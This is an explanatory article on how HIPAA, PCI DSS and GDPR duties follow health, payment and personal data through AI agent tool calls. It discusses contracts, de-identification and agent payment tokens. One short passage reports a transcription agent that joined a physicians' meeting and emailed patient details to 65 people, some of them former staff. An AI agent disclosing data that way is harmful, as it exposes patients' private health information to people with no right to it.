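# Health, payment and personal data in AI agent tool calls: duties under HIPAA, PCI DSS and GDPR

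## How a record travels through a tool call, and which rules follow it

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling tools, which are other programs that look things up, send messages or change records. Hospitals, insurers, banks and shops use agents for office work, such as asking an insurer to cover a scan or answering a customer who disputes a charge. Most of this work uses records about people, and the agent often passes parts of them to other companies.

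Three sets of rules apply to much of this data. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is a US law that protects health information. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers payment card data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data. All three place duties on organisations, not on software, so applying them to an agent begins with working out which organisations hold the data at each step.

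### What a tool call is

A language model only produces text, so it needs a surrounding program to act. The program's developer gives the model a list of tools and the arguments each one accepts. A tool call is a structured request to one of these tools, such as "check eligibility" with a member number and a procedure code. The program runs the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then produces another call or a final answer. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidelines from Spain's data protection authority, treats these calls to databases, websites and other services as one of the defining features of an agent.

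Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The MCP specification divides the work between hosts (the AI applications), clients (connectors inside the host) and servers, which offer the tools and data. A server can run on the hospital's own machines or belong to a company on another continent. The request looks much the same to the model either way, so the person who asked for the work may not know that a patient's details are about to leave the organisation.

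### Two agents at work

Suppose a hospital in Ohio uses an agent to request prior authorisation, an insurer's approval before treatment, for an MRI scan of a patient's lower back. The agent reads the patient's chart and files the request through the insurer's portal. The patient reads Vietnamese, so the agent passes her instructions to a translation service and then sends her the translation with an email tool.

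The other example is an online shop in Madrid. A customer tells his bank that he does not recognise a charge, and the bank sends the shop a dispute notice containing the full card number. The shop's dispute agent reads the notice, looks up the order in the customer database and asks the payment processor for the transaction details. It also runs a web search to check that the delivery address exists.

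Both organisations rent their language model from an outside provider. An agent can run entirely on an organisation's own machines, but the AEPD expects most will use outside services, and the model is often one of them.

### The path of one record

The agent's first call fetches the patient's chart from the hospital's record system. If the hospital runs that system itself, the data hasn't left the hospital yet. However narrow the question, the tool's design determines how much data comes back. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a very similar request at an insurer, where a caseworker asks an agent to assess a lumbar MRI. The eligibility tool returns the full member record, including Social Security number, address and claims history, although the caseworker needs only the coverage status and the network. A search of the policy library then returns a case note about an unrelated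 patient, which someone had uploaded there by mistake. The example is hypothetical, and AWS sells the safeguards. Still, both steps are easy to imagine in an ordinary office, and neither requires an attacker or a malfunction.

Next, the hospital's program sends the fetched chart to the model, which runs on the provider's servers. This is the first time the record reaches another company, and it is easy to miss because the agent seems only to be reading. Language models have no memory of their own, as the AEPD points out, so the surrounding program typically resends the conversation so far at every step. A chart that the agent opened at the start can go to the provider again when the agent is only drafting an email. Some providers avoid the resending by storing the conversation themselves, in which case the chart stays with them between steps.

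The model now writes the arguments for the call to the insurer, choosing from everything it has read. Some fields, like the member number and the procedure code, allow little choice, but a free-text field for the clinical reason can hold the whole chart. The AEPD warns that an agent with too much freedom over its tools may send out information needlessly, because nobody has prepared it to distinguish relevant information from irrelevant. The hospital can inspect and change these arguments until the call runs and the insurer receives the data.

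The translation service and the email provider receive data in the same way, each through its own call. The guidelines describe such calls as "de facto partial outputs" of the system. These calls are not addressed to the person using the agent, and that person and the organisation may not notice them.

*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in 2024 a meeting agent from the transcription company Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. The agent transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

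The insurer then sends back a reply, which may contain facts that the hospital never sent, such as earlier claims. The program passes this reply to the model provider along with everything else, so the provider can end up with more information about the patient than the hospital's chart contained.

A copy of the record can also outlast the task in the agent's memory. Agents often have a memory, which the AEPD divides into a short-term part for the current run and a long-term part that carries over between sessions. Long-term memory can hold facts about a user, or past cases that serve as examples for new ones. An organisation can keep it in one large store for every task, or separate it by task, case and user. If a vendor hosts the memory, one more company holds the record, and AWS notes that memory has its own encryption and retention settings.

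Logs can also hold copies of the record, because the hospital's program, the model provider and each outside service may write down what passes through them. In the AWS example, the log of a single request contains the prompts, the tool calls and the responses. In its guidelines, the AEPD warns that when an organisation uses one model for many tasks, the model's log collects prompts from all of them and can gather information about the same person from unrelated work. It rates the possible harm as greater when an outside company runs the model.

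The shop's agent follows the same route, with a few differences. The card number is in the dispute notice, so it reaches the model provider before the agent calls any tool. The payment processor already has the number because it handled the sale, so it learns little from the agent's request. The customer database may belong to the shop, or a software vendor may host it. The web search sends whatever the model puts in the query to a company that has no part in the dispute and no reason to know about the customer. The query could contain a street address alone or the address with a name and an order number.

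The AEPD suggests first imagining a person doing the same job. In its example, an office assistant or travel agency booking a business trip would use much the same data and contact much the same services as an agent. By that comparison, a hospital clerk would also have used the insurer's portal, a translator and email. The agent adds new recipients, namely the model provider and whoever keeps the agent's memory and logs. For the shop, the search company is probably a new recipient too, because a clerk checking an address would be unlikely to type the customer's name beside it.

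### What each set of rules protects

HIPAA covers protected health information (PHI). According to the US law firm Morgan Lewis, information is probably PHI if it identifies an individual and reveals something about that person's health, in the form of treatment or payment for it. Whether HIPAA applies also depends on who holds the information. *Covered Entities and Business Associates*, a guidance page from the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains that an organisation in neither category does not have to comply with the HIPAA rules. HIPAA therefore does not apply when a patient pastes her own test results into a public chatbot, but it does apply when a hospital's agent sends the same results to a model. State laws can add stricter duties.

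PCI DSS is narrower, and it is not a law. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card networks founded, writes the standard. The networks require banks to enforce it, and the banks write it into their contracts with merchants. A merchant that fails to comply may have to pay charges to its bank or lose the ability to take cards. The standard covers any system that stores, processes or transmits a primary account number (PAN), the full number of the card. It also forbids merchants to keep sensitive authentication data, such as the security code, after a payment has gone through. When the Madrid shop's agent sends the dispute notice to the model, it brings the model provider's systems within the scope of the standard, which the shop may have thought applied only to its checkout.

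The GDPR is the broadest of the three. It protects any information about an identified or identifiable person, including the customer's name, address and order history, as well as the card number when the shop can link it to him. Health data belong to a special category that an organisation may process only under a limited set of exceptions. National authorities such as the AEPD enforce the regulation and can impose fines. The Spanish guidelines also say that an organisation adding an agent to an existing process must review that process again, because the agent can bring in new recipients, new purposes and longer storage.

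| | HIPAA | PCI DSS | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of rule | US federal law | Industry standard | EU law |
| Protects | Identifiable health information | Card numbers and the data that authenticate a payment | Any information about an identifiable person |
| Binds | Covered entities and business associates | Merchants, banks and their service providers | Controllers and processors |
| Enforced by | The Office for Civil Rights at HHS | Card networks and banks, through contracts | National data protection authorities |
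| In the examples | The patient's chart | The card number in the dispute notice | The customer's details, including the card number |

Each set of rules has its own names for the parties:

- A covered entity, under HIPAA, is a health plan, a clearinghouse that converts health data into standard formats, or a provider that sends standard transactions such as claims electronically.
- A business associate, under HIPAA, is an outside party that "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" PHI on a covered entity's behalf, in the words of the regulation that NIST's *business associate* glossary entry reproduces.
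- A controller, under the GDPR, decides why and how to process personal data.
- A processor, under the GDPR, handles personal data on a controller's behalf.
- A third-party service provider, under PCI DSS, is an outside company that handles card data for another business or can affect the security of those data.

A company's role under these rules depends on more than whether it receives a record. The insurer in the hospital example is a covered entity acting on its own behalf, and HHS requires no business associate contract when a provider discloses PHI to a health plan for payment. HIPAA and PCI DSS can also treat the same transaction differently. When a patient pays a hospital bill by card, HHS does not treat the bank that processes the payment as the hospital's business associate, but PCI DSS still covers the card number.

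### How widely health organisations use agents

The estimates for 2026 differ widely, and vendors paid for most of them. The largest recent figure comes from Imprivata, which sells identity and access management to hospitals and commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 250 US healthcare leaders responsible for identity security and AI strategy. Pennic (2026), in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*, reports that 28% of organisations had agents in production, another 44% were piloting or testing them, and 21% planned to deploy them within 12 months.

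The 72% in that headline is the share of organisations where staff deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval "at least occasionally", so it includes organisations where this happens only now and then, or where the tools are not agents. The same leaders' answers about control are more telling. Although 86% felt confident that they could fully govern what agents do, only 17% thought their existing identity and access management systems were sufficient without changes.

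Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness*, published in January 2026, reports much lower live use. Microsoft and The Health Management Academy surveyed and interviewed senior executives at US provider organisations and found that 3% had agents in live workflows and 43% were piloting or testing them, while a third had no plans to explore agents in the next one to two years. The two surveys have similar figures for pilots but different ones for live use. Part of that gap is probably real growth in the months between the surveys, and part may come from whom the researchers asked and what each respondent counted as an agent.

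Growth is at least plausible, since agentic AI seemed rare in healthcare a year earlier. In 2025 the healthcare research firm KLAS heard from more than 3,000 respondents, of whom 17 mentioned agentic AI and one reported using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*. AI of any kind is far more common. A survey of executives at 120 US health systems found that 75% used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*. That figure includes products that call no tools, so it is weak evidence of how many use agents.

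*The 2026 benchmark for building with AI in healthcare* (Paubox, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 151 healthcare leaders, which found 79% using MCP servers to at least a moderate extent, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points either way. Paubox, which commissioned the survey, sells secure email and an MCP server for sending it. The survey included only organisations that already used AI coding assistants and handled PHI electronically, so the 79% applies to keen adopters, not to hospitals in general.

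Pogorelec (2026), in *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*, reports that 93% of the same leaders said real patient information reaches AI coding assistants at least some of the time while staff build, test or debug software. Whenever this happens, the data go to the assistant's vendor. Seven in ten had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the knowledge of IT or security staff, even though nearly nine in ten said that security or compliance staff always or usually review such code before it goes live. Both can be true because reviewers see only the code that someone submits. An organisation may therefore be unable to list all the companies that receive its data, or decide which rules each must follow.

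### Three approaches to lawful use

One approach is to require every company on the path to accept legal duties by contract before it receives any data. Another is to remove identifiers or replace them with stand-ins, so that the data reaching the outside company no longer points to a patient or a card. The third is to pass each of the agent's calls through a gate that allows, blocks or trims it before it runs. The approaches differ on who is responsible when an agent sends a record to another company, how much data a task needs, what a missed identifier means in law, and what the audit log must hold.

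## The first approach: bind every recipient by contract

None of the three sets of rules forbids sending records to an outside company. Hospitals have long used billing firms, and shops have used payment processors. Under HIPAA, a hospital may disclose PHI to a business associate if it "obtains satisfactory assurance" that the associate will safeguard the information, according to the rule text reproduced by the law firm Bricker Graydon. This assurance is given in a written contract, the business associate agreement (BAA). Supporters of the contract approach see the provider of a model or translation tool as one more vendor, which may receive data once it has signed the right terms.

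The approach has three advantages. The agent can work with the whole record, including details in free-text notes that may be needed to justify a scan. The organisation decides who may receive data before any is sent. The vendor also takes on duties that a regulator can enforce. According to HHS, a business associate faces civil and sometimes criminal penalties if it uses or discloses PHI in ways that neither its contract nor the law allows.

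Health lawyers treat the contract as the starting point. Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026), a law firm's guide for healthcare providers, advises that a BAA must be in place before an AI vendor sees any PHI, whatever the provider's intentions and even if the data is used for treatment. If a provider discloses PHI without a BAA, the law presumes a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the PHI was compromised. Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) adds that the agreement should explicitly permit data flows into and out of the AI system, and access by every company involved, including subcontractors and hosting providers.

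Neither firm thinks a signed contract is enough. Holland & Hart call a BAA "necessary, but not sufficient", because the hospital must still have a permitted purpose and, outside treatment, limit the data to what is necessary for that purpose. A hospital also generally needs the patient's authorisation before it puts psychotherapy notes into an AI tool, even if the vendor has signed a BAA.

### What a business associate agreement must contain

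The required terms are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.504 Uses and disclosures* (2018), in a section whose last listed amendment dates from 2013. HHS counts ten of them. The contract must:

- set out how the business associate may and must use and disclose PHI;
- forbid any other use or disclosure, unless the law requires it;
- require safeguards, including those of HIPAA's Security Rule for electronic data;
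- require the business associate to report breaches and other unauthorised uses to the covered entity;
- make PHI available when patients ask for copies, corrections or a list of disclosures;
- hold the business associate to the Privacy Rule wherever it carries out the covered entity's own duties under that rule;
- open its relevant records to HHS;
- require it to return or destroy all PHI when the contract ends, if feasible;
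- require it to bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions;
- let the covered entity end the contract if the business associate violates a material term.

The first term needs more thought for an agent than for a billing firm. The sample contract that HHS published in January 2013 allows either a specific list of purposes or a general reference to whatever the service agreement requires. The general version is convenient for an agent whose tasks keep changing, but it doesn't specify which data flows the parties intended. Morgan Lewis's advice to name the flows suggests using the specific list, which someone has to update whenever the hospital connects a new tool.

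The duty to return or destroy PHI applies to information "in any form", so it covers copies in the vendor's memory and logs. If the vendor cannot feasibly delete a copy, it must keep protecting it and use it only for the purpose that prevents deletion.

The subcontractor term creates a chain of contracts. A model provider that rents servers from a cloud company must sign an agreement with it that contains the same kinds of terms, and the cloud company must do the same with any of its own subcontractors that handle the data. The hospital signs only with the model provider. It does not have to approve the subcontractors, and the section does not require it to inspect anyone. If the hospital knows of a pattern of conduct that materially breaches its agreement, however, it must take reasonable steps to stop the violation and, if those fail, end the contract where feasible. The model provider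 has the same duty towards its subcontractors.

An agreement also divides the risk between the parties. In a November 2024 version of its healthcare terms, OpenAI promised to bind its subcontractors as HIPAA requires. The customer agreed that all the PHI it sent was the minimum necessary, so OpenAI did not undertake to check whether a whole chart was too much. The terms capped OpenAI's total liability under them at the greater of one million dollars and three times the customer's payments over the previous 12 months, though a breach at a large hospital system could cost far more.

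### Processor contracts and transfers under the GDPR

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a similar contract between a controller and each processor. The Madrid shop therefore needs one with its model provider, assuming the provider handles the customer's data only on the shop's behalf. The contract must state the subject, duration and purpose of the processing, the types of data and the kinds of people they concern. The processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality and keep the data secure. It must help the controller answer people's requests about their data and deal with breaches. It must also allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends.

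The GDPR gives the customer more say over subcontractors than HIPAA does. A processor may hire another processor (a sub-processor) only with the controller's written authorisation. The shop can approve each sub-processor by name or give a general authorisation. Under a general authorisation, the provider must announce any change in advance so that the shop can object. The provider must impose the same data protection duties on the sub-processor, and it remains fully liable to the shop if the sub-processor fails to meet them.

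This arrangement suits a fairly stable list of suppliers, such as the cloud companies behind a model, but agents make the list less stable. The AEPD advises controllers to check whether an agent sends personal data to third parties and whether contracts and technical controls keep those exchanges lawful, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. Covington's lawyers think organisations may have to update their processor agreements and their terms for passing data onward, especially where agents pick tools on their own.

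The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to tools outside the European Economic Area, even when the recipient has signed a processor contract. The shop can rely on a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately. The Commission adopted one in 2023 for US companies that certify under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, and the EU's General Court upheld it in 2025. For recipients that no such decision covers, the shop would usually sign standard contractual clauses issued by the Commission and assess whether local law would undermine them.

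Keeping the model in Europe solves only part of this problem. OpenAI offers its API customers storage and processing in Europe, subject to approval, but this commitment does not cover other companies' products and services. If the shop's agent runs on a European server and calls an address-checking tool in Texas, the call is still a transfer and needs its own legal basis under these rules.

### Payment cards and other financial records

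PCI DSS requires more supervision after signing. Version 4.0.1 became the only active version when the standards council, PCI SSC, retired version 4.0 at the end of 2024. According to WithPCI's reference page *12.8 Risk to information assets associated with third-party service provider (TPSP) relationships*, a merchant must list every service provider that receives card data or could affect the security of that data. The merchant must also have a written agreement with each provider, carry out due diligence before engaging it, and check its compliance status at least once every 12 months.

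The provider must acknowledge in the agreement that it is responsible for the security of the card data it handles. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 12.8.2* explains that neither an attestation of compliance nor a statement on the provider's website counts as a written agreement. An applicability note in WithPCI's *12.8.1 A list of all third-party service providers (TPSPs)* states that hiring a compliant provider does not make the merchant compliant.

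Requirement 12.9 places matching duties on the provider. According to Cloudaware's *12.9 Third-party service providers (TPSPs) support their customers' PCI DSS compliance*, the provider must give customers the written acknowledgement and answer their requests for information about its compliance status and about which requirements each party handles.

The Madrid shop must therefore put its model provider on the list. A GDPR processor contract is enough only if it also contains the acknowledgement about card data. Payment Savvy's *Payment Data and AI Tools* warns that a chat workspace, an API and another company's product built on the same model can be very different arrangements, so the shop has to check the terms of the product it uses. PCI DSS is less strict than HIPAA or the GDPR about the provider's own providers. According to guidance that WithPCI reproduces, a merchant "can consider"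 covering them in the agreement, but it does not have to.

Financial records without card numbers come under other rules. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule applies to many financial businesses that are not banks, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. These businesses must choose service providers that can protect customer information, require those protections by contract, and periodically reassess the providers. Banks follow similar guidelines from their own regulators.

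The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment institutions and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers the bank that sent the dispute notice, but not the Madrid shop. If that bank used its own agent, it would have to record its contracts for outside technology services, such as a hosted model, in a register. Each contract must specify where the provider processes data, whether it may subcontract, how the bank gets its data back and when the bank can terminate. Contracts that support a critical or important function must also let the bank inspect and audit the provider, and must include a plan for leaving it. DORA's main aim is to keep financial firms running when their technology fails, so its contract terms supplement those of the GDPR.

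### What the model providers' terms cover

A signed BAA does not cover everything a model provider sells. OpenAI and Anthropic both specify which products and features a customer may use with PHI. For agents, the most important limits are those on features that send data to other companies.

OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide*, dated 27 March 2026, applies to the API and to ordinary workspaces in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu. In those workspaces, OpenAI warns that apps and connectors can transmit information to third parties that do not offer HIPAA-enabled services, and recommends that customers disable them. It gives the same warning about custom versions of ChatGPT built by other companies. Customers may not use web search with PHI because queries can go to outside search companies. The guide does not mention MCP by name, but it makes the customer "solely liable" for any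 HIPAA breach that results from leaving one of the listed features on.

ChatGPT for Healthcare and the "Regulated Workspace", a version of ChatGPT Enterprise for customers with such duties, have separate terms. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* is undated, but it includes Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026. The BAA covers plugins in these workspaces, including apps and plugins that customers create with MCP. However, OpenAI says that a feature's availability does not mean the BAA covers a connected third-party service. The BAA also covers web search in these workspaces, because OpenAI answers the queries from its own index and doesn't pass them to an outside search company.

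Developers who build their own agents usually use the API, which has different conditions. OpenAI's data guide for developers, which is undated but names models as recent as GPT-6.1, describes remote MCP servers as third-party services whose own retention policies apply to whatever the agent sends them. OpenAI's BAA excludes web search with live internet access. It can cover search limited to stored pages if the customer has also arranged for OpenAI to retain no data.

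Anthropic publishes a table of the Claude features its BAA covers, which is undated but refers to agreements accepted after 1 April 2026. The BAA covers web search in Claude Enterprise and the API. Customers can use connectors, including Gmail's, and MCP servers, but the BAA does not cover the data these send to third parties. Anthropic tells customers to process PHI only with features the table marks as covered.

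| | ChatGPT Enterprise, ordinary workspace | ChatGPT for Healthcare and Regulated Workspace | GPT models through the API | Claude Enterprise and API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 27 March 2026 | Undated, autumn 2026 | Undated, names GPT-6.1 | Undated, after 1 April 2026 |
| Connectors and apps | May reach companies without HIPAA terms; customer advised to disable | Feature covered; connected company may not be | Outside services keep data under their own policies | Usable; data sent to third parties not covered |
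| MCP servers | Not named | Feature covered; connected company may not be | Third parties with their own retention policies | Usable; data sent to third parties not covered |
| Web search | Not for PHI | Covered, through OpenAI's own index | Live search not covered; stored pages can be | Covered |

OpenAI counts the plugin feature as covered but leaves open whether the connected service is, while Anthropic excludes connectors and MCP servers from its coverage. Either way, a hospital needs a separate agreement with whoever runs the tool. Aptible, which sells hosting for health software, reports that Anthropic's implementation guide explicitly requires such agreements. It also reports that Anthropic's BAA does not treat data as PHI if the customer submitted them in a way that breaks the guide. The data would still be PHI by law, so the hospital would keep its duties but lose some of its contractual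 protection.

Customers may have little room to negotiate. Morgan Lewis advises each party to assess its needs so that it can negotiate suitable terms, but Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* describes a standard BAA that customers accept with a click and cannot modify. A hospital whose agent needs a feature the BAA excludes must do without the feature, use it without PHI or find another provider.

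Coverage also changes quickly. In January 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026) excluded the coding assistant Codex and agent mode from use with PHI. By the autumn, the BAA covered most of Codex, along with agents that customers build in their workspace. Most changes have widened coverage, but a hospital still relying on the January list in December would be using outdated information.

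### Following the hospital's calls

Suppose the Ohio hospital has a BAA with its model provider and has configured the account as the provider requires. It also has a BAA with its email company, signed years before the hospital had an agent.

The first call fetches the chart from a system that the hospital runs itself, so no outside company needs to sign anything. The model provider then receives the chart under its BAA. The request to the insurer needs no BAA because it is a disclosure for payment. But if the agent reaches the insurer's portal through an MCP server run by a software company, that company handles PHI for the hospital and needs its own BAA.

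The next call sends the patient's instructions to the translation service. They include her name, the date of her scan and the body part to be examined. A developer at the hospital found the service in a public directory of MCP servers and connected it in an afternoon. Translating this information for the hospital makes the service's operator a business associate, but the operator has never signed a BAA, so no contract covers this call.

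The subcontractor term in the model provider's BAA covers only companies that the provider hires to deliver its own service. Both OpenAI and Anthropic treat connected tools as the customer's choice, so the term does not help here. Under the rules that Holland & Hart describe, the hospital has to presume a breach even though the translation was accurate and nobody misused the text. Unless its risk assessment shows a low probability of compromise, it must notify the patient within 60 days of discovering the disclosure. If the agent had done the same for 500 patients before anyone noticed, the hospital would also have to notify HHS within 60 days, and with more than 500 in one state it would have to notify the news media.

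The problem is fairly simple to fix once somebody has found it. The hospital could sign a BAA with the translation company, and with the operator of the MCP server if that is a different company. It could also use the language model to translate the instructions, since the model provider already has the text and has signed a BAA.

The hospital's agreement with its email company covers the email if it includes the account the agent uses. The hospital also needs to check that its agreements cover the agent's memory and logs. Anthropic's BAA covers the memory feature of its API, for example, but not the session records that a customer exports to its own monitoring tools. If the hospital sends those records to an outside monitoring company, it also needs a BAA with that company, because the records contain parts of the chart.

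### Tools whose operators have signed nothing

In the translation example, a person connected the tool, and a careful review could have caught the mistake. Critics of the contract approach worry more about agents that choose their own tools. An agent can select a tool and send it a record within seconds, much faster than lawyers can negotiate an agreement. If the agent can reach a tool whose operator hasn't signed one, the hospital may learn about the disclosure only afterwards.

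Supporters reply that the agent should never have had access to such a tool. The organisation chooses the agent's tools, so it can limit them to those whose operators have signed a contract. The large providers' products give organisations considerable control over this. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026), only a workspace's owners and administrators can add a custom MCP app, and each user must then link an account if the tool requires one. For some apps, administrators can also restrict which domains the agent contacts. OpenAI does not vet custom apps and tells customers to treat anything sent to one as shared externally. Anthropic keeps each connector off until an owner of the organisation's account turns it on.

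This approach works well for an agent with a short, fixed list of tools, but less well when the tools can reach anyone, because a hospital cannot sign a BAA with every website an agent might visit. The providers' terms reflect this. Anthropic's HIPAA configuration blocks its coding and desktop agents from fetching web addresses or using the built-in browser. OpenAI's BAA does not cover browser use or network access for its cloud agents, even in its healthcare workspaces. A hospital that relies on contracts therefore has to give up some useful agent capabilities, at least for tasks involving PHI.

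People can also add tools without using the approved list. Under Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, staff can set up MCP servers on their own computers without any action by an owner, unless the organisation's managed settings prevent it. OpenAI's controls over custom MCP connections in ChatGPT do not directly govern Codex when staff use it from the command line or a code editor, so administrators must configure Codex separately for those uses. The Paubox survey suggested that many organisations do not know what their staff have connected.

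An approved tool can also change after the lawyers have reviewed it. When a ChatGPT administrator allows all of an app's read and write actions, OpenAI's software also turns on a setting that enables any actions the developer adds later. An app that could only look up appointments when the hospital signed the BAA might later send reminders through a text-messaging company. The app's operator would then have to bind that company as a subcontractor, and the hospital would have to check that its BAA permits the new use. Administrators can disable new actions until someone has reviewed them, which gives the hospital time to check the BAA before the new actions send any data.

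## The second approach: remove or replace identifiers before the call

A contract limits what a company may do with a record after receiving it. Even if the Ohio hospital had signed a BAA with its translation service, the patient's name and scan date would still have gone to another company's servers. Under the second approach, the hospital would send the service a text that does not identify her. Anyone who stole that text would learn nothing about her, and the hospital would depend much less on the service's security.

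This approach also reduces legal duties, at least under HIPAA and PCI DSS. The Privacy Rule no longer protects health data that meet HIPAA's de-identification standard, as TechTarget's *De-Identification of PHI According to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* explains. A hospital can then send the data to a company that has not signed a BAA. PCI DSS protects full card numbers, so a system that handles only substitutes for those numbers may fall outside it.

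PCI SSC gives similar advice in the AI principles it published in September 2025. It warns against trusting AI systems with unprotected sensitive data, because they have disclosed such data in their output, sometimes unprompted. An organisation using AI may also not control everywhere the data go. PCI SSC therefore recommends limiting what the system receives.

The organisation puts software between its records and the model. The software replaces each identifier with a placeholder, such as "Patient 1", and keeps a table that links the placeholders to the real values. The model reads and writes only placeholders. If a tool needs a real value, the software inserts it after the model has written the call. Because the software processes the full record, a hospital must either run it on its own machines or have a BAA with the company that does. The software can also miss identifiers, since no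 detector finds all of them.

This method works well for translation. Instructions about metal objects and arrival times are the same for every patient, so the service can translate a letter with placeholders for the name, date and place. The hospital's software then replaces the placeholders in the Vietnamese version with the real details. If the letter contains nothing else that identifies the patient, the service receives no PHI and does not become a business associate.

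### HIPAA's two routes to de-identification

HIPAA recognises two ways to de-identify health data. HHS's 2012 *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* calls them Safe Harbor and Expert Determination.

Safe Harbor is a checklist of 18 types of identifier. The hospital must remove all of them, for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

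- names;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover;
- dates more specific than a year, and ages over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers;
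- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs;
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

A data set that includes parts of identifiers, such as patients' initials or the last four digits of their Social Security numbers, does not meet the standard, according to JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance*. Many programs mask numbers but leave the last four digits visible, so a hospital could easily believe mistakenly that it had met the standard.

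The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient. HHS interprets "actual knowledge" as clear and direct knowledge. For example, if a note describes the patient as a former president of the state university, removing her name is not enough. But knowing about research on re-identifying people does not alone count as actual knowledge.

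The checklist makes an exception for codes that let the hospital find the patient again. The hospital may not derive the code from information about the patient, use it for any other purpose or disclose how to reverse it. A randomly assigned placeholder can meet these conditions, but a scrambled medical record number does not, because it is derived from PHI. An expert may still accept a scrambled number under the other route. When the hospital's software puts the real name back, the text becomes PHI again.

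Expert Determination relies on a judgement about risk instead of a checklist. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of identification is "very small", a phrase that John D. Cook's *HIPAA De-identification Expert* quotes from the rule. HHS sets no numerical threshold for this. The expert must consider whether an anticipated recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other information reasonably available to the recipient, and must document the methods and results.

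Expert Determination is more flexible, since an expert may let the hospital keep dates or places that Safe Harbor would remove. But it is harder to apply to an agent, because the agent writes new text in every call and the hospital may connect other tools later. With a research database, the expert can examine the actual data and ask who will receive them. Expert Determination therefore seems more practical for a fixed workflow, such as translating appointment letters, than for a general-purpose agent.

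### Stand-ins for card numbers

Card numbers are easier to replace than health records because they have a standard format and few tasks need the whole number. The council's AI principles suggest payment tokens or single-use PANs for agents that have to make payments. For other tasks, they suggest truncated PANs, or encrypted PANs that leave the bank identification number (BIN) readable. The BIN is the first six or eight digits, which identify the issuing bank.

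These methods have different effects on the scope of PCI DSS:

| Method | What the agent sees | Is the agent's system in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Token from a payment processor | A stand-in value that only the processor can link to the card | Not if the system cannot recover the PAN and is separate from systems that can |
| Single-use PAN | A working card number that is valid for one purchase | The shop should assume so unless its bank or the card network confirms otherwise |
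| Truncated PAN | Some of the digits, with the rest permanently removed | Not if the system cannot recover the missing digits and is separate from systems that hold full PANs |
| Encrypted PAN with a readable BIN | The issuer's digits, followed by encrypted ones | Yes if it can reach the key; possibly not if another organisation holds the key |

Tokens differ in what a thief could do with them. A processor may give a shop a token that can only look up past payments. Other tokens can start a new payment, which makes them more like card numbers. The council has long warned that these tokens may remain in scope even if nobody can convert them back into PANs. Its AI principles recommend restricting such tokens, for example to one merchant, a maximum total or a short lifetime.

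Truncation permanently removes digits, whereas masking only hides them on screen and leaves the full number in storage. A merchant may generally keep the first eight digits of a 16-digit number and four others. That leaves 10,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and the checksum built into card numbers reduces them to 1,000. If the agent's system also holds a simple hash of the same number (a fixed scrambled value that anyone can recompute), a thief can hash all 1,000 candidates and see which one matches. PCI DSS therefore requires extra controls where truncated and hashed versions of the same number are both present, and it requires a secret key for hashes that protect stored PANs.

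Encryption alone does not usually take a merchant out of PCI DSS scope, because the merchant can still decrypt the card numbers. A model provider that receives only encrypted numbers and has no access to the key is more likely to be out of scope. PCI SSC updated its answers on encrypted and hashed card numbers in March 2026, so merchants relying on older advice should check the current versions.

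### How agent payment schemes keep the card number from the agent

Since 2025, card networks and technology companies have introduced schemes that let an AI agent pay for a consumer's purchases without receiving the card number.

Visa and Mastercard both announced token systems for AI agents in April 2025, called Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Both build on the tokens already used in phone payments. A cardholder registers a card and authorises an agent, and the network issues a token for that agent. The cardholder can limit what the agent may spend. When the agent buys something, the network matches the token to the real card before the issuing bank approves the payment, so the agent never needs the card number (PAN).

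Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, also provides evidence of what the customer approved. The customer signs digital "mandates" that record what the agent may buy or what is in the basket. A separate credentials provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the card data and supplies what the payment requires. The shopping agent handles the mandates and the basket but has no access to the card data. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a broader shopping standard from January 2026, can use the same method for payment.

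OpenAI and Stripe, a payment processor, released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month as Google's payment scheme. The customer chooses a card in a checkout form, outside the text that the model reads. Stripe then issues a Shared Payment Token, which works only for one merchant, up to a set amount and for a limited time. ChatGPT passes this token to the merchant, which uses it to charge the customer.

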